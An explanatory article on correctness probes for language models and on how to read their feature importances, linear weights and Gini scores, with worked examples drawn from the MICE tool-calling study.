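# Reading a trained correctness probe: feature importances, linear weights and their limits

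## What a correctness probe is and how one is built

A correctness probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal signals to predict whether its output is correct. To build one, a researcher collects a few hundred or a few thousand of the model's answers, marks each one right or wrong, and records numbers from the computation that produced it. The researcher then fits an ordinary statistical model that predicts the mark from the numbers, leaving the language model unchanged. The fitted probe estimates the probability that a new answer is right, and software can use that estimate to decide whether to show the answer, pass it to a person or hold back a risky action.

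Because the classifier is simple, a researcher can also list how much each input contributed to its predictions. The list may show where in the language model the signs of an error lie, but how reliable it is depends on the labels, the inputs and the type of classifier.

### Layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. The model multiplies the last layer's hidden state by an output matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) examines GPT-2, an OpenAI model whose largest version has 48 layers, vectors with 1,600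 coordinates and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each token in that version therefore has 48 hidden states, and a probe can use any of them.

### Labels

When a reference answer exists, the simplest way to label an output is exact match, which counts it as correct only if it is identical to the reference, so a harmless variation counts as an error. For code, running the program is a better test. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, ran each model-written program against the task's unit tests, which execute the code and compare its results with the expected ones. Free-text answers are harder to label, since "USA" and "United States of America" may both be right, so researchers often have a second language model, called a judge, grade them. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, used Qwen3-32B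 as their judge and found one grading error when they checked a sample of 200 answers by hand.

Besides adding noise, faulty labels can train a probe to detect something other than correctness. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, limited a model to 224 tokens per answer on grade-school maths problems, and 60.6% of the answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that had a readable result were correct. Many of the apparent mistakes were answers cut off by the token limit, so a probe trained on those labels would have learned in part to predict long solutions. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, report that rule-of-thumb labels can create a signal that looks real even when the probe is applied to other data.

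### Two kinds of input

Each number a probe takes as input is a feature. Some probes use a few dozen to a few hundred engineered summaries, each with a name. One of the simplest is raw confidence, the product of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, computed several more at every layer. Entropy measures how widely the layer's prediction spreads over the vocabulary. Token rank is where the layer's prediction ranks the token that the model eventually produced. Their other summaries record how improbable that token was at the layer, and whether it was in the smallest set of tokens holding, say, 90% of the probability.

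Such summaries require an intermediate layer to have a prediction. The logit lens produces one by applying the model's own output matrix to that layer's hidden state, as if the layer were the last. This works because layers add to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so the middle layers mostly share a coordinate system with the final one. On GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that early layers decode to nonsense or shallow guesses, and that a rough version of the final prediction often appears by the middle layers. The logit lens works less well on other models. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, got nothing interpretable from it before layer 21. Their alternative, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer, but Liu and colleagues found that it gave their classifiers no advantage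 in predicting correctness.

The other kind of input is the hidden state itself, with every coordinate as a feature. For Qwen3-14B, that means 5,120 unnamed numbers from one token at one layer. A large importance for "entropy at layer 30" refers to a quantity that researchers can define and measure elsewhere, but readers learn almost nothing from a large weight on coordinate 2,117 until someone finds out what that coordinate varies with. Researchers who use raw coordinates therefore tend to interpret the whole set of weights as one direction in the vector space.

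### Two classifiers

A logistic regression is a weighted sum. It multiplies each feature by a weight, the coefficient, adds the products to a constant, and treats the total as the log-odds that the answer is correct:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Suppose a probe has a weight of 2 on raw confidence, a weight of 1 on a similarity score, and a constant of −1.5. An answer with confidence 0.9 and similarity 0.7 gets log-odds of 1.8 + 0.7 − 1.5 = 1.0, or a probability of about 0.73. Training adjusts the weights to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Correctness probes usually add an L2 penalty, a term proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which keeps the weights near zero unless larger ones improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

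A random forest is a collection of decision trees and has no weights. Each tree sorts answers through a series of yes-or-no tests on single features. For example, if 40 of 100 answers are correct, the test "raw confidence above 0.6" might split them into two groups of 50, one with 32 correct answers and the other with 8. At each split, the training procedure searches for the feature and cut-off that leave the two groups purest, usually measured by Gini impurity, which is zero when a group contains only one label and highest when the labels are evenly mixed. Splitting continues until the groups are pure or the tree reaches a depth limit. A new answer follows the tests to a final group, and its score is the share of training answers in that group that were correct. A single tree fits a good deal of noise in its training data, so the forest averages many trees and makes them differ. In scikit-learn's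 *sklearn.ensemble*, a standard software module for this, each tree by default trains on a random sample of the examples drawn with replacement, and a further setting limits how many features the procedure considers at each split.

### AUROC, calibration and the option of asking the model

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks answers. It equals the probability that, in a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one has the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged.

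A probe is well calibrated when its probabilities match how often answers are right, so about 70% of the answers that receive about 0.7 should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by predicted probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. A probe can have an ECE of zero and still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. If 60% of a model's answers are right, a probe that always returns 0.6 has no calibration error, but its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. A probe can also rank answers well and be poorly calibrated. When Xi and colleagues moved a probe from trivia questions to competition mathematics, its ranking carried over but its probability scale did not.

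People train probes because a probe can predict correctness better than the confidence a language model states on request. Xi and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.178 and an AUROC of 0.825, while a logistic regression on the hidden state just before the answer had an ECE of 0.015 and an AUROC of 0.948. Stated confidence seems to reflect something other than accuracy. According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), it followed the later decision to answer or abstain more closely than it followed correctness in 14 of 16 comparisons on reasoning models, although it remains a useful signal in those models. The probe's advantage also depends on the task. For Llama 3 8B, Liu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.590 for stated confidence on the multiple-choice test MMLU, against 0.798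 for a forest on logit-lens summaries. On TriviaQA the two were almost equal, at 0.783 and 0.790.

A high AUROC can make a probe look better than it is. Xi and colleagues' probe mostly picks up which questions the model can answer. When they compared only right and wrong answers to the same question, its AUROC for Qwen3-14B was 0.650.

### MICE for CATs

*MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, April 2025) describes a probe small enough to follow from end to end. The initials stand for model-internal confidence estimation for calibrating agents with tools. A tool-calling agent turns a request into a call to another program, such as a weather service with the arguments "Sydney" and "5 days". A wrong call can misinform the user or even delete files, so it helps to estimate the probability that a call is right before executing it.

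The language model in their main analysis is Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. It receives a request along with eight worked examples and writes a tool call, always taking the most probable next token. Subramani and colleagues then apply the logit lens to each of the 31 layers below the last. For layer *i* and position *t* they take

yₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ = argmax( hₜ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾ · W_out ),

where h is the hidden state at the preceding position and W_out the output matrix. In words, they keep the single token that the layer ranks highest at each position, which gives a string as long as the real call. For the Sydney request, layers 5 and 15 yield scraps of code and foreign scripts. At layer 25 the words "weather", "Sydney" and "Australia" turn up among debris, and layer 31 comes close to the finished call.

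Next they measure how similar each of the 31 strings is to the final call, using BERTScore, which runs both texts through a separate language model (here DeBERTa), matches up their tokens and scores the resemblance. They hypothesized that a call that takes shape gradually over the later layers deserves more trust than one that changes abruptly in the last few. To the 31 similarities they add raw confidence, calculated without the formatting tokens that every call contains, for a total of 32 named features.

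The requests come from simulated trial and error (STE), a synthetic dataset covering 50 programming interfaces. GPT-3.5-turbo produced the reference calls using feedback from running them, and a call by Llama counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. The probes train on 1,500 calls, 30 for each interface. Another 750 calls are used to choose settings, and a final 750 are used for testing. Subramani and colleagues used scikit-learn to fit two classifiers to the same features. One is a logistic regression with an L2 strength of 2. The other is a forest of 1,000 trees with a maximum depth of 20 that considers 10 of the 32 features at each split (the max_features setting).

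The name of their summary score, the utility AUC, can be confusing. Suppose that executing a correct call earns 1 credit, doing nothing earns 0, and executing a wrong call loses c credits. Executing then gains credit on average whenever the probability of being right exceeds τ = c / (1 + c). This threshold is 0.9 if a mistake loses 9 credits and 0.1 if it loses one ninth of a credit. For each τ, the probe decides whether to execute each test call, and the credit is averaged over all the calls. The utility AUC is the mean of these averages over 999 thresholds from 0.001 to 0.999.

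An agent that never acts has a utility AUC of 0, and an overconfident estimator can score below 0, so a value of 0.14 does not mean the ranking is worse than chance, as it would for an AUROC. Unlike AUROC, the utility AUC also drops when the probabilities are in the right order but on the wrong scale. The table gives the test results for Llama 3 8B, including a smoothed version of ECE that does not use bins.

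| Estimator | Smoothed ECE (lower is better) | Utility AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence, used directly | 0.184 | 0.001 |
| Raw confidence, recalibrated by histogram | 0.041 | 0.110 |
| Raw confidence, recalibrated by kernel regression | 0.039 | 0.118 |
| MICE logistic regression | 0.037 | 0.125 |
| MICE random forest | 0.040 | 0.144 |

The highest possible score is the language model's own accuracy, since a perfect estimator gains one point for each correct call and loses none. A sensible estimator should score at least as well as one that returns the accuracy *a* for every call, using no information about individual calls. That baseline scores a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a). If the probes executed every call at the lowest risk level, the scores there are consistent with an accuracy of about 42%, which gives a baseline of roughly 0.10. The increase from 0.118 to 0.144 is therefore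 a sizeable part of what any estimator here gains over the baseline, and the logistic regression's lead over recalibrated confidence is small.

### Probes in 2026

Several of the newer probes drop the engineered summaries and fit a penalised logistic regression directly to hidden states. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, did this for tool calls, using the hidden state of the call's last token as input and an automatic code checker for labels. They ran 18 models and analysed those that got more than 80% of their calls right. Most of the probes exceeded an AUROC of 0.80 at most layers. Perplexity, a confidence score computed from the same token probabilities as raw confidence, had an average AUROC of 0.62 on models with about 8 billion parameters and 0.80 on those with 70 billion. Their probe predicts errors instead of correct calls, which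 leaves the AUROC unchanged but reverses the sign of every coefficient. This matters when comparing weights across publications.

A probe can also run before the model answers. Di Cicco used the hidden state of the prompt's last token to predict whether Qwen3-4B's program would pass its tests. The AUROC was 0.881, averaged over 50 random splits of 444 tasks. However, *HARISSA* (2026) reports that the state after the answer predicts correctness better than the state before it, and *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that calibration error is lower after the solution than before it in most of the network.

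### Why people read the fitted probe

These scores don't show what the probe relies on. Subramani and colleagues had a hypothesis about the later layers, but a good utility AUC does not confirm it, because the probe might rely almost entirely on raw confidence. So they inspected both classifiers and found that raw confidence ranked first in each. They cautioned that the remaining weights might be underdetermined, meaning that quite different weights could have predicted about as well.

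A more practical motive is to reduce computation. Each BERTScore in MICE requires a second language model to process another string, so an engineer who could show that half the layers contribute nothing could skip those layers' scores on every call.

People also read probes to check whether they rely on shortcuts. Long programming tasks tend to be hard, and Di Cicco found that prompt length alone predicts success with an AUROC of 0.657, so a probe on hidden states could be measuring length indirectly. When he subtracted from each coordinate the part that prompt length predicts linearly, the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.881 to 0.842, so most of the signal in that case did not come from length. But when Villuri and colleagues tested transfer to other data, they matched or beat hidden-state probes with ten features of the visible answer text. For small models, *Geometry of Confabulation and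 Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states improve on the best prompt-only baseline by about three percentage points or less, which is within the variation between test folds.

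## Deciding which question the reading should answer

An engineer who wants to drop half the layers from a probe, a researcher who suspects a shortcut and a researcher with a theory about where answers take shape may all ask which signals matter. The phrase covers at least four questions:

1. Is the feature associated with correctness by itself?
2. Does it add anything that the other features lack?
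3. Does this fitted probe's output depend on it?
4. Does the language model use it in producing the answer?

The engineer needs to know what a layer adds to the others. The person looking for a shortcut needs to know what the fitted probe depends on. The theory may be a claim about association or a stronger claim about the language model's own computation. The same feature can score high on one of these questions and zero on another, so a ranking means little unless the reader knows which question it answers.

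### Defining the four questions

Information theory gives exact definitions of association and added information. If an answer is correct with probability p, the uncertainty about its label is the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 when the label is certain. The mutual information between the label Y and a feature X,

I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

is the average number of bits of uncertainty that disappear once X is known. It is zero only if X and Y are independent, so it also picks up relationships that are not straight lines. Added information is the same difference, calculated when all the other features are already known:

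I(Y;X|rest) = H(Y|rest) − H(Y|X, rest).

A feature can have either kind of information without the other. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two small cases. If one feature fully determines the label and a second is a noisy copy of the first, the copy is associated with the label but adds nothing once the first is known. If two features are independent coin flips and the label is 1 exactly when they differ, each flip alone has zero mutual information with the label but adds a full bit once the other is known.

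Both quantities describe the data and would be the same if nobody had trained a probe. The probe's dependence on a feature X is a property of the fitted function. The function does not depend on X if changing X, with the other inputs held fixed, never changes the output. In a logistic regression, that means X has a coefficient of zero. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, further distinguish a feature's importance to one fitted model from its importance to the training procedure, which can only be measured by fitting the model repeatedly on different samples. A feature might matter a great deal to one fitted probe and very little to another.

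Whether the language model uses a feature is a causal question. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) faced the same problem with classifiers trained on brain recordings. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, they use the standard definition that X is a cause of Y if setting X from outside changes the distribution of Y. Applying this definition to a correctness probe requires changing the language model's hidden states, and Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decodability is Not Causality* that a probe's weights cannot substitute for that intervention. The question also needs rewording for engineered summaries. Llama never computes a BERTScore between layer 20 and its finished tool call, so we can only ask whether it uses whatever in the hidden state made that score high.

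How much information a signal adds is a poor guide to cause and effect. Weichwald and colleagues give the example of a stimulus that changes one brain signal, which in turn changes another. The later signal adds no information about the stimulus once the earlier one is known, even though the stimulus affects it. Successive layers of a language model also feed into one another, so a layer that adds nothing to a probe may still be part of the computation.

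### Two copies and a weaker signal

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and half are correct. Features A, B and C are each yes or no. A matches the label 90% of the time, and B is an exact copy of A. C matches it 70% of the time, and among answers with the same label, its mistakes are independent of A's. The answers fall into four groups.

| A and B | C | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Share correct |
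|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 315 | 15 | 0.955 |
| yes | no | 135 | 35 | 0.794 |
| no | yes | 35 | 135 | 0.206 |
| no | no | 15 | 315 | 0.045 |

By themselves, A and B each provide 1 − H(0.9) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about correctness, while C provides 1 − H(0.7) = 0.119 bits. A and B are therefore much more strongly associated with correctness than C is.

The ranking reverses when each feature is assessed with the other two already known. A adds 0 bits because B already gives its value, and B adds 0 for the same reason. With A and B known, 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain. C then splits the answers into 660 where it agrees with A, with an entropy of 0.267 bits, and 340 where it disagrees, with an entropy of 0.734 bits. The weighted average is 0.425 bits, so C adds about 0.044 bits. In the feature-selection terms set out in *From global to local MDI variable importances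 for random forests* (Sutera, Louppe and colleagues, 2021), C is "strongly relevant" because no combination of other features replaces it, while A and B are only "weakly relevant".

A and B each get a zero because removing one leaves its copy in the probe. Removing both would lose 0.456 bits, about ten times what C adds, so the two zeros don't show that both are dispensable.

The choice of performance measure can also hide the value of C. If both kinds of error matter equally, the best rule is to call an answer right when the share correct in the table is above one half. This rule always gives the same verdict as A, so accuracy is 90% with or without C. But adding C raises the AUROC from 0.900 to 0.936, because it sorts the answers into four levels instead of two.

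C would also be useful in a tool-calling agent. Under the MICE scoring rule, if a correct call earns 1 credit and a wrong call loses 5, the agent should act only when the probability that the call is correct exceeds 5/6. With A alone, it executes the 500 calls where A is yes and earns 450 − 250 = 200 credits. With C, it can skip the 170 of those calls where C is no and earn 315 − 75 = 240 credits. An engineer who read the probe for accuracy alone would have deleted C and lost the extra 40 credits.

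### What one fitted probe depends on

None of these figures shows where a trained probe has put its weight. With yes coded as +1 and no as −1, the best logistic regression for this example is

log-odds = 2.20 A + 0.85 C.

Since B always equals A, moving the weight of 2.20 from A to B, or splitting it into 1.10 on each, would not change the probability the probe gives any answer.

The two probes agree on every answer but behave differently when someone changes the inputs. Permutation importance is the performance lost when a feature's values are shuffled across examples without retraining the probe. If all the weight is on A, shuffling A cuts accuracy from 90% to 50%, and shuffling B has no effect. If the weight is split equally between A and B, the shuffled A still matches B half the time, and accuracy in those cases stays at 90%. The rest of the time A and B cancel out and the answer depends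 on C, which gives 70% accuracy. Average accuracy is therefore 80%, a loss of 10 points, and shuffling B causes the same loss. So A's importance is 40 points in one probe and 10 in the other.

Ewald and colleagues found something similar in a simulation with 10,000 observations. Two of their five features were near-copies of each other and unrelated to the target, but their linear model included the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. This term is close to zero on unshuffled data because the two values nearly cancel. Shuffling either feature destroyed the cancellation, so permutation importance marked both as relevant. It also missed a feature that was associated with the target, presumably because the model relied on a close copy. Permutation importance correctly described the model's function in both cases, but it would have misled anyone who took it as a list of features associated with the target.

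### Which reading addresses which question

A reader of a trained probe has six common options. The table applies each of them to the example.

| Reading | What it measures | Question it bears on | Result for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini importance | Total fall in impurity from a feature's splits, averaged over a forest's trees | A mixture of association and added information | About 0.25, 0.25 and 0.07 bits in an idealised forest that uses entropy as its impurity |
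| Coefficient | Change in log-odds per unit of the feature, with the others held fixed | Dependence of the fitted probe | Any division of 2.20 between A and B; 0.85 for C |
| Pattern | Covariance of each feature with a linear probe's score | Association, with the probe's score standing in for the label | 2.47, 2.47 and 1.55, however A and B share the weight |
| Permutation importance | Loss of performance after shuffling a feature | Dependence of the fitted probe | In accuracy, 40, 0 and 0 points, or 10, 10 and 0 |
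| Refit ablation | Loss of performance after removing a feature and training again | Added information | 0, 0 and 0.044 bits; in accuracy, 0 for all three |
| Intervention on the language model | Change in the answer after someone alters a hidden state | Use by the language model | Unknown, since the data cannot settle it |

The Gini row comes from a formula that Sutera and colleagues discuss. It gives a feature's importance as a weighted average of I(Y;X|S) over every subset S of the other features, assuming unlimited data and trees, categorical features, entropy as the impurity and a randomly chosen feature at every split. The term for the empty subset measures association, and the term for the full subset measures added information. For A the terms range from 0.531 bits down to 0, so the forest still ranks A well above C even though deleting A would lose no information. Ordinary forests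 choose the best of several candidate features at each split, and a strong feature can then keep a weaker one from being chosen. The MICE forest is of this kind, so the formula is only a rough guide to its importances.

Ewald and colleagues show that refit ablation measures added information exactly if performance is measured by cross-entropy, the average penalty for giving the true label a low probability, and both the full and the reduced probe are the best possible. The increase in cross-entropy then equals I(Y;X|rest). With other performance measures, a drop of zero is harder to interpret, as C's zero drop in accuracy illustrates.

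The MICE scores already allow a crude comparison of this sort. The forest, which used the 31 layer similarities as well as raw confidence, scored higher than recalibrated raw confidence alone. The similarities as a group therefore seem to help, though part of the difference may come from using a forest instead of recalibration. This comparison doesn't show which of the 31 similarities are responsible, and neither does the fact that raw confidence ranked first in both classifiers.

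### The dispute over the word "important"

Researchers disagree about whether a feature with no relation to the label should count as important. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, say it should not. They require that a feature have non-zero importance only if it is statistically associated with the label, a condition they call the statistical association property. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) earlier proposed the same condition as a preliminary definition of importance in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*.

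Their reason is that doctors, auditors and scientists use the scores to decide whether a model is sound, find new relationships or choose something to change in the world, and in each case they assume that an important feature is related to the outcome. Coefficients and permutation importance do not guarantee this, because a probe may give weight to a suppressor, a feature that is unrelated to the label by itself but helps cancel noise in another feature. A doctor who sees a high score on a variable known to be unrelated to the disease might reject a good model.

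Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, address a different task, interpreting a given function. They want a feature absent from the function to get zero importance, however closely it is correlated with the label. They also object to scores that shrink merely because features overlap. In a linear model with standardised features, if two features have a correlation of 0.9, the usual conditional measures reduce the importance of each to 19% of its squared coefficient, although a one-unit change in either moves the prediction as much as it would if they were uncorrelated. This matters if the correlation might not last. If a software update corrupted B in the example above, a probe with all its weight on A would work as before, while one with all its weight on B would fail. B's association with correctness in the old data could not be used to tell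 the two probes apart.

Each definition has an awkward case. Under the association requirement, neither coin flip can count as important, although together they determine the label completely. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that looking at features one at a time is insufficient for this reason, but argue that measuring importance jointly requires causal knowledge of how the data arose, which generally cannot be obtained from the data alone. If the fitted function defines importance, A can be all-important or irrelevant depending on an arbitrary division of weight. Wilming and colleagues add that correlated features cannot vary independently in practice, so changing one alone tests the model on inputs that may never occur.

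In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two versions of the Shapley value, a method that divides a prediction among its features by averaging each feature's effect over every possible order of adding them. One version breaks the correlations between features and credits only those the model uses, while the other preserves the correlations and also credits features that merely accompany the ones used. They argue that the right choice depends on the application, and they report experiments supporting each version.

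One test used a logistic regression that predicted loan defaults and let hypothetical applicants reset their highest-ranked features to the average. The predicted risk fell far more when the features were ranked by the version of the importance score that breaks correlations. The other test used real measurements of 1,000 genes and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The version that preserves correlations recovered more of the 40, because the fitted model had picked a few genes from each correlated group and ignored the rest.

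This seems right, and the two camps are closer than their definitions suggest. Haufe and colleagues write that no single explanation can serve a developer pruning unused inputs, a regulator checking for discrimination and a physician worried about confounding. Wilming and colleagues accept that a feature's influence on the output is useful for debugging. The remaining dispute is mostly about what a reader may assume when a score is labelled only "importance".

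Checking a correctness probe for shortcuts requires looking at both its weights and how well each feature predicts correctness alone. If a probe has a large weight on prompt length, its output depends on length, but it might be using length to correct another feature instead of treating long prompts as likely failures. The shortcut is more plausible if length predicts correctness by itself, as Di Cicco found for programming tasks. That still doesn't prove the probe uses the shortcut, because a feature can both predict correctness and correct another feature.

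## Reading Gini importance from a random forest

A random forest has no coefficients, so most readers use Gini importances, also called mean decreases in impurity, to see what a fitted forest relies on. Scikit-learn and similar software compute these scores from the trees themselves. The MICE forest has 32 of them, one for each feature, and they add up to 1. Each score measures how much of the forest's separation of right answers from wrong ones came from splits on that feature.

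### Calculating the score

A node is a group of training answers that have passed the same tests so far, and the root is the node that holds all of them. If a share p of the answers in a node are correct, the node's Gini impurity is

G = 2p(1 − p).

This is the chance that two random draws from the node, with replacement, have different labels. A split that divides a node of n answers into groups of n_L and n_R lowers the impurity by

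ΔG = G(node) − (n_L/n)·G(left) − (n_R/n)·G(right).

A feature's importance in one tree is the sum of these falls over every node that splits on the feature, with each fall multiplied by the share of all N training answers that reached the node. Averaging over the T trees of the forest gives

Imp(X) = (1/T) Σ_trees Σ_(nodes split on X) (n/N)·ΔG.

Scikit-learn then scales the scores so that they add up to 1.

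Suppose a tree is trained on 100 answers, 70 of them correct. The root has an impurity of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The first split, on raw confidence, puts 60 answers on one side, 54 of them correct, and 40 on the other, 16 of them correct. Their impurities, 0.18 and 0.48, average 0.30 when weighted by size, so the split lowers the impurity by 0.12. The tree then splits the group of 40 on the similarity score of one layer, into 20 answers with 12 correct and 20 answers with 4 correct. Impurity in that group falls from 0.48 to 0.40, but only 40% of the answers reach this split, so it contributes 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.032. Raw confidence accounts for 79% of the total reduction of 0.152, and the layer feature for 21%.

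The score has no sign. If the answers with low similarity had been the ones with 12 correct out of 20, the layer feature would still have scored 0.032. A feature can even count in favour of an answer in one branch and against it in another, and both splits add to its importance. So a high Gini importance for "similarity at layer 25" does not mean that similar strings are associated with correct calls. Finding the direction requires checking separately how the share of correct answers changes with the feature.

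Scaling the importances to add up to 1 also hides how much impurity was removed. Before scaling, they add up to the impurity at the root minus the average impurity of the final groups, here 0.42 − 0.268 = 0.152. *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* (Scornet, 2020) proves this for trees that predict a number and notes that it holds for other impurity measures too. The tree here removed 0.152/0.42, or 36%, of the impurity in its training data. After scaling, the importances from a forest that removed only 2% would also add up to 1. The importances of a useless probe look like those of a good one, which is a reason to check performance on test data before reading them.

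### The score in an idealised forest

Breiman, who introduced random forests in 2001, proposed the score as a rule of thumb, and for years nobody had worked out what quantity it estimates. Louppe (2014), in *Understanding Random Forests*, derives the formula behind the scores given earlier for an idealised forest. Besides categorical features, unlimited data and trees, and a random choice of feature at each node, it assumes that a split makes one branch for every value of its feature and that a branch continues until it has used every feature once. With entropy as the impurity and p features, the importance of X is then

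Imp(X) = Σₖ 1/[C(p,k)·(p − k)] · Σ_(S of size k) I(Y;X|S),

where k runs from 0 to p − 1, C(p,k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of p, and S runs over the sets of k other features.

Each branch uses the features in a random order, and the weight on I(Y;X|S) is the chance that exactly the features in S come before X. The sets S of each size have a total weight of 1/p. The Shapley value uses the same weights, and Sutera and colleagues study when the importance equals the Shapley value.

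In the earlier example, A and B were copies of each other and C was a weaker signal. In a random ordering of the three, A comes first with probability 1/3 and adds its full 0.531 bits. It comes second, after C alone, with probability 1/6 and adds 0.456 bits. In every other order B comes before A, so A adds nothing. A's importance is therefore 0.177 + 0.076 = 0.253 bits. B has the same score and C has 0.069. The three scores add up to 0.575 bits, the total information the features jointly provide about the label.

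Louppe proves that the importances always sum to the total information. A feature scores zero only if it reveals nothing about the label in combination with any set of the other features, and adding such a feature doesn't change the other scores. The same results hold for Gini impurity, with importance measured by the fall in impurity instead of in bits. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) points out that the choice of impurity measure affects the scores in these random trees but not the shape of the trees.

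Limiting tree depth removes terms from the sum. Louppe shows that if the trees stop after q splits, only sets of fewer than q other features contribute. The MICE forest has a maximum depth of 20, so at most 19 other splits can precede any split on a branch. Its importances therefore do not measure what a feature adds to the other 31 combined.

### How a strong feature masks a weaker one

Ordinary forests do not meet most of these conditions. They split continuous features in two at a threshold, so the same feature can appear several times on a branch, and they learn from limited data. Choosing the best of several candidate features at each split also leads to masking, in which a feature goes unused because a slightly better one is chosen instead.

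In Louppe's example, one feature predicts the label perfectly and another is a slightly noisy copy of it. If the feature for each split is chosen at random, the two have almost equal importance. If both are compared at every node, the root always splits on the perfect feature. That split leaves nothing to explain, so the noisy copy scores zero, as an irrelevant feature would. Adding a third, useless feature while still comparing two at a time gives the noisy copy a nonzero score again, because the perfect feature is sometimes left out of the comparison. So in an ordinary forest, even useless features can change the scores of the others.

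The effect can also be partial. Louppe used the seven lights of a digital clock display to predict which digit from 0 to 9 is showing. The lights determine the digit, so their importances always add up to log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. Changing only a setting of the forest, so that the trees compared all seven lights instead of picking one at random, raised the importance of the lower-left light from 0.66 to 0.84 bits and the upper-left from 0.58 to 0.80. The top light fell from 0.41 to 0.31 and the lower-right from 0.22 to 0.12. The upper-right light overtook the middle one in the ranking.

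If a forest compares two of the features A, B and C at each node, every pair includes A or B, so each tree splits on one of those first. The trees split on C only lower down, so its score drops from 0.069 bits to 0.044 bits, the amount it adds to A and B.

Breiman and colleagues anticipated the problem for single trees. Their 1984 measure also credited a feature at nodes where splitting on it would have closely matched the split the tree actually made. The forest version omits this credit and relies on the random choice of candidate features to let masked features be used in some splits, which only partly solves the problem.

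### How copies divide the credit

Masking happens between features of unequal strength, whereas identical features share their importance equally. Suppose m features have the same value as one another on every answer. A split on any of them sorts the answers the same way, so the training procedure breaks the tie at random. Over many trees, each copy is chosen equally often at equally good nodes, so if the group's total importance is g, each copy gets g/m.

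If the trees compare all the features at every node, the number of copies doesn't affect g either, because the available splits are the same. Each copy then has exactly 1/m of the importance the feature would have alone. If each node compares only a random subset of the features, the group's total rises a little as copies are added, because the subset is more likely to include at least one of them.

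The table applies Louppe's formula to the running example with different numbers of copies of A. In a random order, C comes before all m copies with probability 1/(m + 1) and then contributes 0.119 bits. Otherwise it contributes 0.044 bits.

| Copies of A | Importance of each copy | All copies together | Importance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.493 | 0.493 | 0.081 |
| 2 | 0.253 | 0.506 | 0.069 |
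| 10 | 0.052 | 0.524 | 0.050 |
| 11 | 0.048 | 0.525 | 0.050 |
| 31 | 0.017 | 0.529 | 0.046 |

With eleven copies of A, C ranks first, although alone it carries less than a quarter of the information in A. With 31 copies, C's score is 2.7 times that of any copy. Louppe saw the same reversal on the clock display. The lower-left light was the most important of the seven, but adding five copies of it dropped its score below all the others.

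Copies of a feature can also raise the importance of a different feature. In the example with two coin flips, where the label is 1 exactly when they differ, each flip has an importance of 0.5 bits because splitting on it is informative only after a split on the other. If the data contain a second copy of the first flip, the second flip comes after at least one of the copies two times out of three. Its importance rises to 0.67 bits, and the two copies have 0.17 bits each.

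Features that are similar but not identical share importance in much the same way, and masking also affects their scores. Louppe advises breaking down a suspicious score by the number of features used earlier on the branch. A feature with high importance near the root and none lower down probably duplicates another feature.

### The ranking in the MICE forest

Subramani and colleagues found that raw confidence was roughly three times as important as other features in the MICE forest for Llama 3 8B, and they saw no other obvious pattern. They call the scores "Gini coefficients", which normally measure income inequality, but they presumably mean the Gini importances that scikit-learn computes.

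The importances suggest that the forest relies more on the 31 layer similarities together than on raw confidence, even though confidence scores about three times as high as a single layer. If confidence counts as 3 and each layer similarity as 1, the total is 34, so the similarities hold 31/34, or about 91%, and confidence holds about 9%. This is an estimate, because it uses a rounded ratio and treats all the layers as equal. If the ratio of three applied to the highest-scoring layer and the average layer scored half as much, the layers' share would be 84%. For confidence to hold half the total, the average layer would have to score about a thirtieth of what confidence does.

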